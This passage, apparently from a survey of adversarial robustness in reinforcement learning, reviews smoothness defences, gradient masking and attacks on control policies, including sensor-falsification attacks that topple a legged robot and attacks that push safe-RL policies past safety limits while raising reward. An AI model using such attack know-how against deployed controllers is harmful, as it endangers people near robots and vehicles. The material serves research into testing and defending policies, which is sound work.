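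In Pong, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 20, the spectrally normalised networks had an estimated constant of only 6 and lost by nearly 19 points without an attack. The Cayley networks had an estimated constant of 16.6 and won by 20 points. The most robust networks used the more flexible Sandwich layers with a limit of 10. They still won by 19.5 points without an attack, and a myopic attack needed an ℓ2 size of more than 200 to beat them, compared with a size of 19.5 for a standard network.

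**Behaviour cloning.** Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply a similar idea to policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, without seeing any rewards. Each layer has a trainable cap cᵢ on how much it can magnify the largest change among its inputs, and the product of the caps limits the whole network. Training adds the penalty

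λ · max(c₁c₂…c_M − L, 0)

where M is the number of layers and L is the chosen limit. The penalty vanishes once the product falls below L, so training doesn't flatten the policy any further. With a product of 4 and a budget of 0.05, no torque can change by more than 0.2.

Wu and colleagues also derive a limit on lost return, but it assumes that the next-state probabilities change gradually with the action, as measured by total variation distance. MuJoCo is deterministic, so two slightly different torques lead with certainty to two slightly different states, and the total variation distance between those outcomes is 1, the maximum. The limit on lost return therefore does not cover their Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid policies, though the limit on the torques still holds. They tested these policies and one for the pole-balancing task CartPole under several levels of noise, and report that the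 cap did not seem to reduce performance much.

### Caution when choosing the action

A policy that isn't smooth can also resist false readings if it allows for them when choosing an action. In pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a list of possible true states that fit its observations and past actions. It finds each action's lowest Q-value across those states and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose two positions are possible. Moving up is worth 5 in the first and −10 in the second, while moving right is worth 3 and 2. The agent moves right because the lowest value for that action is 2, compared with −10 for moving up.

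The original method applies this rule both in training and when deployed. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, introduced a variant, PB-GT, that uses the pessimistic rule only to collect training data under attack. PB-GT learns ordinary Q-values and, when deployed, takes the action with the highest one. They tested each set of learned values with both rules.

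The first task was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching the gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for every other move. The adversary could shift the reported position by one cell. The worst case below is the lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the no-attack case, averaged over 500 training runs.

| Learned values | Rule in use | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest value | 7 | −969 |
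| PB-GT | Highest value | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Training on attacked data gave almost no protection by itself, and most of the improvement came from the rule in use. But that rule performed very poorly on this grid even without an attack. The agent usually tracked three or four possible positions, some of them next to the bomb, and in about 70 per cent of unattacked episodes it wandered until the 1,000-step limit.

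On a continuous version of the grid with a smaller relative budget, caution lowered the unattacked score much less. Ordinary Q-learning scored 4.1 without an attack and −18.1 against a learned attacker, while the pessimistic agent scored 3.7 and 1.3. A 10-step PGD attack left ordinary Q-learning at 4.1, so a myopic test would not have revealed its weakness. On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the pessimistic rule to an ordinary network without retraining it. The network kept the full score of 500 under random noise and under a simple search for harmful readings. When it instead chose the action with the highest value, its scores fell to about 291 and 300, respectively.

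The learned attackers in these last two tasks could not see the agent's list of possible states, so the results probably make the pessimistic agent look more robust than it is. On the small grid, its average return was −159 against attackers without that information and −435 against attackers with it. The agent also needs an accurate model of how the system moves, and on CartPole each decision took about 34 times as long.

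## Why do local tests miss failures?

Smoothing usually raised a policy's worst return in these experiments, but planned attacks still did far more damage than myopic tests indicated. Some causes are outside the policy, in how the controlled system responds to its actions. Others are in the choice of test states or the gradients a test uses.

### The same change in action, with different results

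In the tanh example, the largest change in action was not the most harmful. Even identical changes can have different results, because the outcome depends on what the system does next.

Take the one-dimensional system from earlier, in which x is the distance from the target:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ

The controller sets u to −0.7 times the observed x, and the motor limits u to the range from −1 to 1. By local standards, this controller is well behaved. Its slope never exceeds 0.7, and near the target, with correct readings, x halves at every step because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The motor limit matters only farther from the target. At x = 5, the motor's full effort cancels the growth (1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5), and beyond 5 the motor is too weak to bring the system back.

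Now suppose that the system starts at the target and the sensor always reads too low:

| Step | x, sensor reads 3 too low | x, sensor reads 4 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 3.95 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 5.83 |
| 20 | 4.20 | 10.11 |

With an error of 3, x settles at 4.2, but with an error of 4 it passes 5 at the fifth step. After that, the system cannot recover even if the sensor is repaired, so the attacker can stop.

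The threshold between the two outcomes follows from a short calculation. If the sensor reads e too low and the motor is within its limit, then

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.7(xₜ − e) = 0.5xₜ + 0.7e

This settles where x = 0.5x + 0.7e, which gives x = 1.4e. Holding x there takes an action of −0.2x, or −0.28e. The motor's action can't exceed 1 in magnitude, so the largest error the system can tolerate is 1/0.28, or about 3.57. At that error x settles at 5, the point beyond which the motor can't bring it back.

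The next x is higher when the current x is higher and when the reading is lower, so an attacker maximizes x by under-reporting by the full budget ε at every step. For a system that starts at the target, 3.57 is therefore the exact threshold for ε against every attack, including planned ones.

A maximal action difference (MAD) search near the target would miss this failure. For any x between −1.5 and 1.5, an attacker with an observation-error budget of either 3 or 4 can force the motor to either limit. The largest change in action is therefore the same for both budgets, although the system survives a budget of 3 and fails at 4. These errors are large compared with the recoverable range, but the units are arbitrary. With a motor a hundredth as strong, the threshold for failure would be 0.0357.

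The threshold also depends on the system, which a test of the policy alone cannot measure. If x grows by a factor c per step without control and the controller's gain is k, the same calculation gives

largest survivable error = (1 − c + k) / (k(c − 1))

as long as k is more than c − 1 and no more than c.

| Growth factor c | Gain k | Point of no return | Largest survivable error |
|---|---|---|---|
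| 1.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 8.57 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 5 | 3.57 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.33 | 1.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The top three rows use the same controller, so it would have the same smoothness score in each. In the bottom two rows, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.3 makes the controller smoother but cuts the largest error it can tolerate by more than half.

Control engineers have long known about this danger. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) stressed the case of an unstable system whose motor or valve has reached its limit. The printed version, Stein (2003), lists as a basic fact that feedback systems with unstable components are only locally stable. It uses a stick balanced on a hand to show how the difficulty of control depends on the system. A stick a quarter as long topples twice as fast, and below some length nobody can balance it.

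### A weakness without a neural network

The controller above is one line of arithmetic, so its failure cannot come from a badly fitted network. The same is true of the grid with traps, where the policy is an exact table of best moves.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the balance between the two kinds of weakness differs by task. They think most of the weakness in Atari games comes from the network, which has to extract the position of a ball or a car from thousands of pixels. This would explain why smoothing worked so well in Pong and Freeway. A walking robot receives its joint angles directly, so its policy has less to extract, and more of the risk may come from how it uses the readings.

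### States that nobody tested

The clipped controller fails at x = 5, a state it never visits in normal use, so a tester who recorded only ordinary runs would have no data from there. Learned policies have the same problem, and their own small errors can be enough to move them away from the recorded states.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study a learner that copies an expert from recordings and cannot practise on the system. There is no attacker, the expert's policy is smooth, and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. They prove that in some such problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator still makes much larger errors in use than on the expert's recorded states, and that the ratio between the two grows exponentially with the number of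 steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to identify the real system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore makes at least one system unstable, so small errors grow. If they grow by 20 per cent per step, an error of 0.001 becomes 9 after 50 steps.

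In a simulation of such a system, a standard imitator's errors built up over time. Taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. A test on the expert's recorded states would have wrongly ranked the learned policies above both.

This is consistent with the earlier bound that uses an average over recorded states, because that bound gives no useful limit for policies that output a single action. When actions come from a short list, an imitator can match most of them exactly, and its errors grow much more slowly.

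The theorem concerns specially constructed systems, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show that simple copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states. In their simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time also did better. An observation attack is worse than chance errors in one respect, because the attacker can choose the sign and timing of each small error.

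### Chaotic walking

Errors can also grow while a robot is walking well. The trained policies cause the chaotic motion that Young and Pugeault found, in which nearly identical runs drift apart. When a passive controller took no actions, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ was zero on every task.

Whether such drift matters for the return depends on the discount factor γ. A small displacement δ grows to about δ·exp(λt) after t steps, while discounting multiplies the reward at that step by γ^t. The total effect stays proportional to δ only if λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Above that value, a tiny displacement can change the return greatly. Young and Pugeault cite a similar result that Wang, Herbert and Gao proved for small changes to the policy's weights. Above the same threshold, the return can become a fractal function of the weights, varying sharply at every scale.

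Policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) have exponents well above the threshold. In *GIFT*, the exponents ranged from 0.043 to 0.206 across six walker and humanoid tasks. *GIFT* attributes this to the reward. The humanoid walking reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so it doesn't encourage the policy to control the arms and legs beyond what the torso needs.

The remedy in *GIFT* is to give the policy a second reward that covers every reading. The program runs the trained policy from 128 starting positions and keeps the best run as a reference. It then fine-tunes the policy to stay close to that run, with a reward of

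1 / ((κ · distance)² + 1)

where the distance is between the new observation and the one that should come next in the reference run, and κ sets how quickly the reward falls. For SAC, this cut the exponents by factors of 8 to 56, and five of the six ended below 0.01. The tenfold reduction reported for the method as a whole doesn't hold for PPO, whose exponents fell by a factor of about three at most and rose slightly on one task.

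PPO's results on the humanoid walking task also show why a low exponent can mislead. PPO had an exponent of 0.012, compared with 0.192 for SAC, but scored only 28 points out of a possible 1,000, while SAC scored 920. PPO's low exponent may reflect the stability of a humanoid that has collapsed.

Closed-loop stability seems to help against noisy readings. Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to imagine future states. The penalty is the variance between three imagined futures from the same starting point. With Gaussian noise on every observation, the penalised policies did better on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. The connection is loose, because on one task the penalty raised both the Lyapunov exponent and the return without noise. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit chaotic motion by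 repeatedly nudging a robot towards its worst runs, but they did not train such an attacker.

A check of single actions can't detect any of this, because the drift comes from the policy and the body together.

### High reward and unstable control

A controller can earn a high average return and still be unstable in some versions of a task. Its stability depends on both its slope and how strongly the system responds to the control input. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) illustrates this with two simple systems. If x changes at a rate of −x + u, a controller u = kx is stable for any k below 1. If the rate is −x + 20u, k must be below 0.05. A slope of 0.5 is therefore stable in the first system and unstable in the second, but training for average reward may still produce it if systems of the first kind are common enough.

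Song and colleagues trained PPO on a simulated task in which a robot presses a peg against a surface with a chosen force at a chosen position. The stiffness of the surface varied randomly between 1 and 31. As training went on, the average return stayed steady, but more and more runs oscillated or drifted away from the goal. By the end, just under 0.5 per cent of 8,000 test runs had large errors. With a stricter limit on the error, the share of bad runs rose from 0.06 per cent after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85 per cent after 9,000.

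The robot experiments described earlier usually averaged results over 50 episodes, so they could easily miss failures this rare. If 0.5% of runs fail, 50 episodes will include no failures about 78% of the time.

The peg drifted because training episodes lasted only 8 seconds. A policy could earn a high reward by holding the peg near the goal for that long, even if the system's natural resting point was elsewhere. Song and colleagues saw the drift because they ran their tests for 16 seconds.

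Song and colleagues then changed the stiffness and other physical parameters. Most PPO runs missed the required accuracy, even for a policy that had shown almost no instability under the original conditions. A version of PPO with an added stability constraint had no unstable runs in the original test and stayed accurate after the change. The experiment covers one task with no sensor attack, and they say it is an open question how often the problem arises in reinforcement learning.

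Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) point out in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* that training a policy for return doesn't guarantee that the body whose orientation or position it steers will stay at the goal, or come back after a small push. The network may output a small non-zero command at the goal, which moves the body away. Tariq and colleagues subtract that command from the policy's output, then check that small errors shrink before analysing the system further.

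Passing a local stability test does not determine the size of the safe region. For rotations, if the goal is stable, the system provably has at least one other orientation at which it stays put, so the policy cannot reach the goal from everywhere. The safe region can also change while the policy stays the same. If a motor delivers a scaled version of each command or pushes along slightly rotated axes, the region has to be recomputed, but any smoothness score for the policy would be unchanged.

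### Gradients that mislead the test

Unlike the tests discussed so far, some tests miss failures because they measure the policy incorrectly. Many tests use gradients to find damaging inputs, but a network's gradients can be useless for this even when such inputs exist, a problem called gradient masking.

Suppose the clipped controller first rounds each reading to the nearest 0.01. It behaves almost exactly as before, and a sensor that reads 4 too low still drives x past 5. But rounding makes the action a step function of the reading, so the controller's slope is now zero at almost every x. A Jacobian test would measure zero sensitivity there, and PGD would have no gradient to follow. A tester could recover a slope of about 0.7 by changing the reading by 0.1 and comparing the two actions.

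*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses a staircase function against CLEVER, a test that estimates a network's steepest slope from gradients at random points. The function is flat between jumps, so when it is applied to a fragile classifier's inputs, every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then gives the classifier a high robustness score, as if its output were constant, although it is as easy to fool as before.

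CLEVER can fail even on Lipschitz continuous functions, the only kind its theory covers. A staircase function is not Lipschitz continuous because it jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The resulting function is Lipschitz continuous, with an enormous Lipschitz constant. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a single reading, the chance that any of 1,000 random samples lands on one is about 0.1 per cent, so CLEVER will almost certainly estimate the constant as zero.

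Goodfellow also argued that this can happen by accident. The output of a sigmoid unit flattens at both ends, and when its input is large enough, the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. CLEVER's output does not show when this happens, so a tester with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), describing CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their own network works. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the staircase when computing the output but treats it as a straight line when computing the gradient. For the rounded controller, this would give the correct slope of 0.7.

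One test applied BPDA to a large image classifier with two kinds of masking, reducing the number of colour levels and JPEG compression. If masking had caused CLEVER to overstate the safe distance, its estimate would have risen. But for the most likely wrong class, the estimate fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with fewer colour levels and to 0.115 with compression.

Weng and colleagues conclude that this remedies Goodfellow's concerns. It does if the tester knows about the masking step and can replace it, as Goodfellow had already allowed might be possible. Their conclusion is less convincing for masking that arises unnoticed in training. They point out that CLEVER reads the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids saturation at the output. But Goodfellow's warning also covers units inside the network, and many control policies use tanh units there, which saturate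 in the same way. Weng and colleagues also expect random sampling to escape small regions with bad gradients, but this does not help if the regions are large.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) shows how large the effect of accidental masking can be. The study used reinforcement learning to train image classifiers, not controllers. Each episode is a single decision, in which the network labels an image and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for networks with the same six-layer design. The attacks do not all use the same kind of budget, so figures are comparable only within a row.

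| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD, which adapts its step size | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD examples made on the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

When tested with PGD alone, the classifier trained with reinforcement learning was about eleven times as accurate as the ordinary one. Under the other attacks, the difference almost disappeared. Images made to fool the ordinary classifier reduced the reinforcement-learning classifier's accuracy to 8.3 per cent, so there were damaging images that PGD had failed to find. Zou and colleagues traced this failure to the gradients. Successive PGD steps pointed in nearly the same direction on the ordinary classifier but often in opposing directions on the one trained with reinforcement learning, where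 the gradients were also about a sixth as large.

The cause is less certain than the effect, because the networks trained by reinforcement learning went through the data 2,000 times, compared with 100 for the others. Longer training may account for part of the change. Reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily make control policies mask their gradients. In 2017, Huang and colleagues ruined many Atari policies with a single gradient step.

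Some patterns in attack results can reveal masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists relations that should hold when gradients are informative. Many-step attacks should beat single-step attacks, attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, and examples computed on the network itself should do more damage than examples computed on a similar substitute. The last relation fails for the classifiers above. Ahmed's standard PPO policy for moving robots on a grid violates the first, since a single gradient step did far more damage than ten.

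The rule about gradients needs care with controllers, because a learned adversary uses no gradients but can beat MAD by planning ahead, even when the gradients are sound. To isolate masking, a tester has to give both attacks the same goal, for example by comparing a gradient search for the largest change in action with a random search for the same thing.

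## What happens beyond small perturbations?

Nearly every test described so far keeps the false reading inside a small box around the true one, but real faults can fall well outside it. For example, a camera can slip in its mount and shift the whole picture by a pixel, and an orientation sensor can drift by several degrees.

Removing the limit on perturbation size altogether isn't useful, because then almost any policy fails. Only a policy that ignores its readings is certain to act the same way over the full input range. With the hand-worked policy a = tanh(2s₁ − s₂), an attacker who can set both readings anywhere between −1 and 1 can give 2s₁ − s₂ any value from −3 to 3. The attacker can then produce any action between −0.995 and 0.995, which is almost complete control of the motor. Smoothness only protects a policy against small enough perturbations. With a Lipschitz constant of 4, a budget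 of 0.5 allows the action to change by 2, the whole range from −1 to 1.

For larger perturbations, some other limit has to replace the box. Engineers can measure how large a sensor's errors get, and physics rules out many false observations. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Real errors also tend to drift instead of flipping sign at every step, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to avoid noticeable effects.

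### Ordinary changes to the image

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six simple image changes on ordinary DQN policies for five Atari games. The changes use no gradients or weights, and each applies the same rule to every frame. She compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to each frame that alters the policy's action.

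The table gives the damage on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score, averaged over 10 runs.

| Change | Setting | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | computed for each frame | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Brightness and contrast | varies by game | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Blur | 3×3 or 5×5 pixels | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
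| Rotation | 1.4 to 5 degrees | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Shift | up to 2 pixels each way | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Compression artefacts | varies by game | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Change of perspective | corners move 1 to 3 pixels | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The ordinary changes did more damage than the computed ones in 24 of the 30 cases, although many of the differences are too small to mean much.

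Korkmaz compared how visible the changes were using LPIPS, which feeds two images through an image-recognition network and compares the activity in several layers. LPIPS matches human judgement of similarity better than counting pixel differences does, and a lower score means the images look more alike. The ordinary change scored lower than the computed one in 27 of the 30 cases. The change of perspective did more damage than the computed one and scored lower in all five games. In Pong, it scored 0.014, compared with 0.613 for Carlini–Wagner.

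A small ℓ∞ budget, usually one brightness level per pixel, excludes most of these changes, even the ones a player would barely notice. For example, when the picture shifts by one pixel, the pixels at the edge of a bright ball take on the brightness of the background, which may be a hundred levels darker.

The comparison has limits. Carlini–Wagner is a myopic attack that looks for the smallest change, so a planned attack could do more damage. The settings also differ from game to game, and an attacker would need trial runs, perhaps on a similar policy, to find ones that work. Some of the changes are probably visible, although Korkmaz calls them imperceptible. In Riverraid, each pixel value s became 2.4s − 275, so if pixels run from 0 to 255, every pixel below 115 turned black.

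She then tested policies trained to resist small perturbations, using SA-DQN and RADIAL, which trains on computed bounds for the Q-values. She tested both methods with six changes in two games, BankHeist and Pong, for a total of 24 cases. The damage was at least 0.88 in 22 of them, about the same as for ordinary policies. The one clear success was SA-DQN on blurred BankHeist images, where the damage was 0.003, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SA-DQN had produced a Pong policy with every move certified, but only for changes of one brightness level.

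In some conditions, adversarially trained policies did worse than ordinary ones. When Korkmaz brightened every pixel by between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policies' performance collapsed, while the ordinary policy's barely dropped. She argues that computed perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them does little to protect against broad changes such as brightness. She concludes that adversarial training makes policies less robust overall. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that adversarial training fails to protect policies, because the two kinds of policy did about equally badly at the settings in the table.

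Attacks on other camera-driven policies now include such changes. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) alters the endoscope image that guides a surgical robot, using either an imperceptible computed perturbation or a subtle change in the image's overall appearance. Some attacks push the robot's action as far as possible from normal, and others steer it in a chosen direction.

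### One pattern for a whole game

The attacks in earlier sections compute a new perturbation at every step. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a single perturbation is enough. She computed a perturbation for one random frame and added it to every frame of another episode. She then repeated this with a perturbation computed in a different game. As a control, she added random noise of the same ℓ2 size, having chosen a size at which noise does little harm.

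The damage scale is again 0 to 1. The results below are for elastic-net perturbations, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game | New perturbation each frame | One pattern, same game | One pattern, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
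| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A pattern from another game did far more damage than noise in all six games. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that policies for different games learn to rely on some of the same fragile features. But the result depends on how the pattern is computed. With plain Carlini–Wagner perturbations, patterns from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

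In JamesBond, the fixed pattern was much more harmful than perturbations tailored to each frame. The tailored perturbations pushed the policy towards a different wrong move each time, while the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same move, which stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the altered moves became one particular move, and the player got stuck. A constant pattern that involves no planning can therefore do more harm than a myopic attack, because the errors it causes are consistent.

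Patterns computed on ordinary policies also worked on policies trained with SA-DQN. In Pong, a pattern from the same game caused damage of 1.0, and one from CrazyClimber caused damage of 0.66. If that SA-DQN policy was as well certified as Zhang and colleagues' policy, these patterns must have changed at least some pixels by more than the certified budget.

### A walking robot with realistic sensor errors

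Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, based the attacker's limits on experience with real robots. They attacked a controller that the winners of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge had used on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The learned attacker could add an error of up to 3 degrees to each of the robot's three orientation readings. It could also issue misleading commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning. In simulation, it could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. The 3-degree limit has a physical basis, since motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times, even on a flat indoor floor. Shi and colleagues did not perturb the joint angles because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

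They also limited how quickly the attacker could change each perturbation, to at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. An orientation error therefore took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees. Attackers trained by plain reinforcement learning tended to jump between the extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do, so they also penalized an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the attacker's network during training. Smoothness training, described earlier as a way to protect the policy, was used here to make the attack more realistic.

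The attacker lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and gained extra reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the attacker for lowering the robot's reward, it didn't learn to make the robot fall, because a fallen robot earns zero while one that walks badly keeps collecting penalties. A search for the lowest return could therefore have missed falls, the most dangerous failure.

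The attack used false orientation readings and misleading commands to make the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real machine. The operators stopped the real trial before the robot hit the floor. With the orientation errors scaled down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. As with the clipped controller, a modest increase in the error made the difference between recovery and failure.

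In simulation, commands, pushes or false readings alone did not make the robot fall, but any two of them together did. By changing the attacker's reward, Shi and colleagues also found attacks that drove the robot's body into its own front leg or pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. On stairs, the attacker turned the robot towards an edge and then tipped it over.

Less systematic tests missed such weaknesses. On a simpler controller, four standard tests with pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same force limit caused a fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, and the quickest took 4 seconds on average. A learned attacker, slowed to match human reactions, took 1.4 seconds. These tests used pushes and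 commands, so they show the value of a planned search but not how well people would do with false readings.

Further training of the ANYmal controller, with the learned attacker present 5 per cent of the time, appeared to remove the weakness. New attackers failed to topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as well as before. The method does not guarantee that no other weaknesses remain, and the study did not include attacks on the 208 terrain readings.

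### Attacks that raise the reward

Some failures can be harder to notice than the quadruped's falls because the controller still appears to do its job well. Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps spent over a speed limit, below a threshold.

In many such tasks, a policy can earn more reward by breaking the limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy is unsafe, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. An attacker who raises the reward of an optimal safe policy therefore makes it break the limit, even without knowing what the limit is.

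The maximum-reward attack does this by searching for the false reading that leads to the action with the highest estimated reward. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack is much less effective at causing violations. It lowers the reward, but a robot that earns less because it moves slowly or clumsily may also stay away from danger. In one task, MAD caused fewer violations than random noise did.

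In the Run tasks below, a robot must move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the ant. Each entry gives the reward, then the safety cost.

| Task | Training | No attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | Safe training only | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 |
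| | With smoothness penalty | 534 / 0 | 567 / 12 |
| | Against this attack | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Ant, Run | Safe training only | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 |
| | With smoothness penalty | 700 / 0.7 | 724 / 123 |
| | Against this attack | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | Safe training only | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 |
| | With smoothness penalty | 436 / 0.3 | 469 / 94 |
| | Against this attack | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |

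The smoothness penalty prevented most of the violations in the first task and none in the other two. In those two, the smoothed policies earned more reward under attack than when they were not attacked, so they would have looked robust if judged by reward. Training against the attack worked much better but reduced normal reward by 11 to 39 per cent. Smoothing does help in some settings. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, it reduced the safety cost of the attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection.

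An attack that raises reward is harder to notice because people usually look for trouble when performance drops. A delivery robot that arrives early gives its owner little reason to investigate. Even a separate safety monitor can fail if it relies on the same sensors. If an attacker makes a car's speed reading too low, the controller accelerates, and a monitor using the same reading still shows a legal speed. The attack is sometimes easier to notice, though. In two of the six tasks tested, including the car's Circle task, it sharply lowered the reward of the policy that had only safe training.

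*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends these attacks to teams. The attacker has full access to the policies but can falsify the observations of only some agents. The others may compensate, as when cars make room for a neighbour that drifts out of its lane. The attack therefore first chooses the actions for the compromised agents that would do the most harm after the rest of the team makes its best small correction. It then searches within the budget for false observations that bring the compromised agents as close as possible to those actions.

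In one simulated task, six agents jointly controlled robotic hands to turn an object. The attacker compromised three of the agents with a budget of 0.06. The results below are for the version of the attack that directly targets safety cost. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

| Training method | No attack | MAD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 615 / 0 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 626 / 16 | 635 / 26 |
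| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 507 / 98 | 538 / 130 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 532 / 40 | 552 / 47 |

A tester who used MAD on MAPPO-Lag would have recorded no safety violations. Planning around the team's response adds less than readers may infer from the table. A simpler attack, which maximises the estimated safety cost without modelling any response, reached a cost of 19 on MAPPO-Lag, and the results of both attacks varied by about 9 between episodes.

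With two or three compromised agents, the attack did the most damage at a perturbation budget of about 0.06 and less at larger budgets. The best possible attack would never weaken as the budget grew, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. The search therefore failed to find the worst perturbations at the larger budgets, and a tester who tried only the largest budget would have underestimated the danger.

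Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost from a one-step attack. The limit grows in proportion to the budget and with the square of the number of compromised agents. They suggest that compromising more agents may therefore do more harm than enlarging the perturbations. That is plausible, but the actual damage may grow more slowly than the limit. As a defence, they propose comparing predicted and observed safety costs, so that detecting an attack doesn't depend on a fall in reward.

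### Opponents that mislead by how they move

An attacker may not need to alter the readings. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated robots in two-player contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. They trained the blocker with PPO against a fixed runner, the same way a learned adversary is trained, using less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner's own training.

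The resulting blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over or failed to finish. This blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

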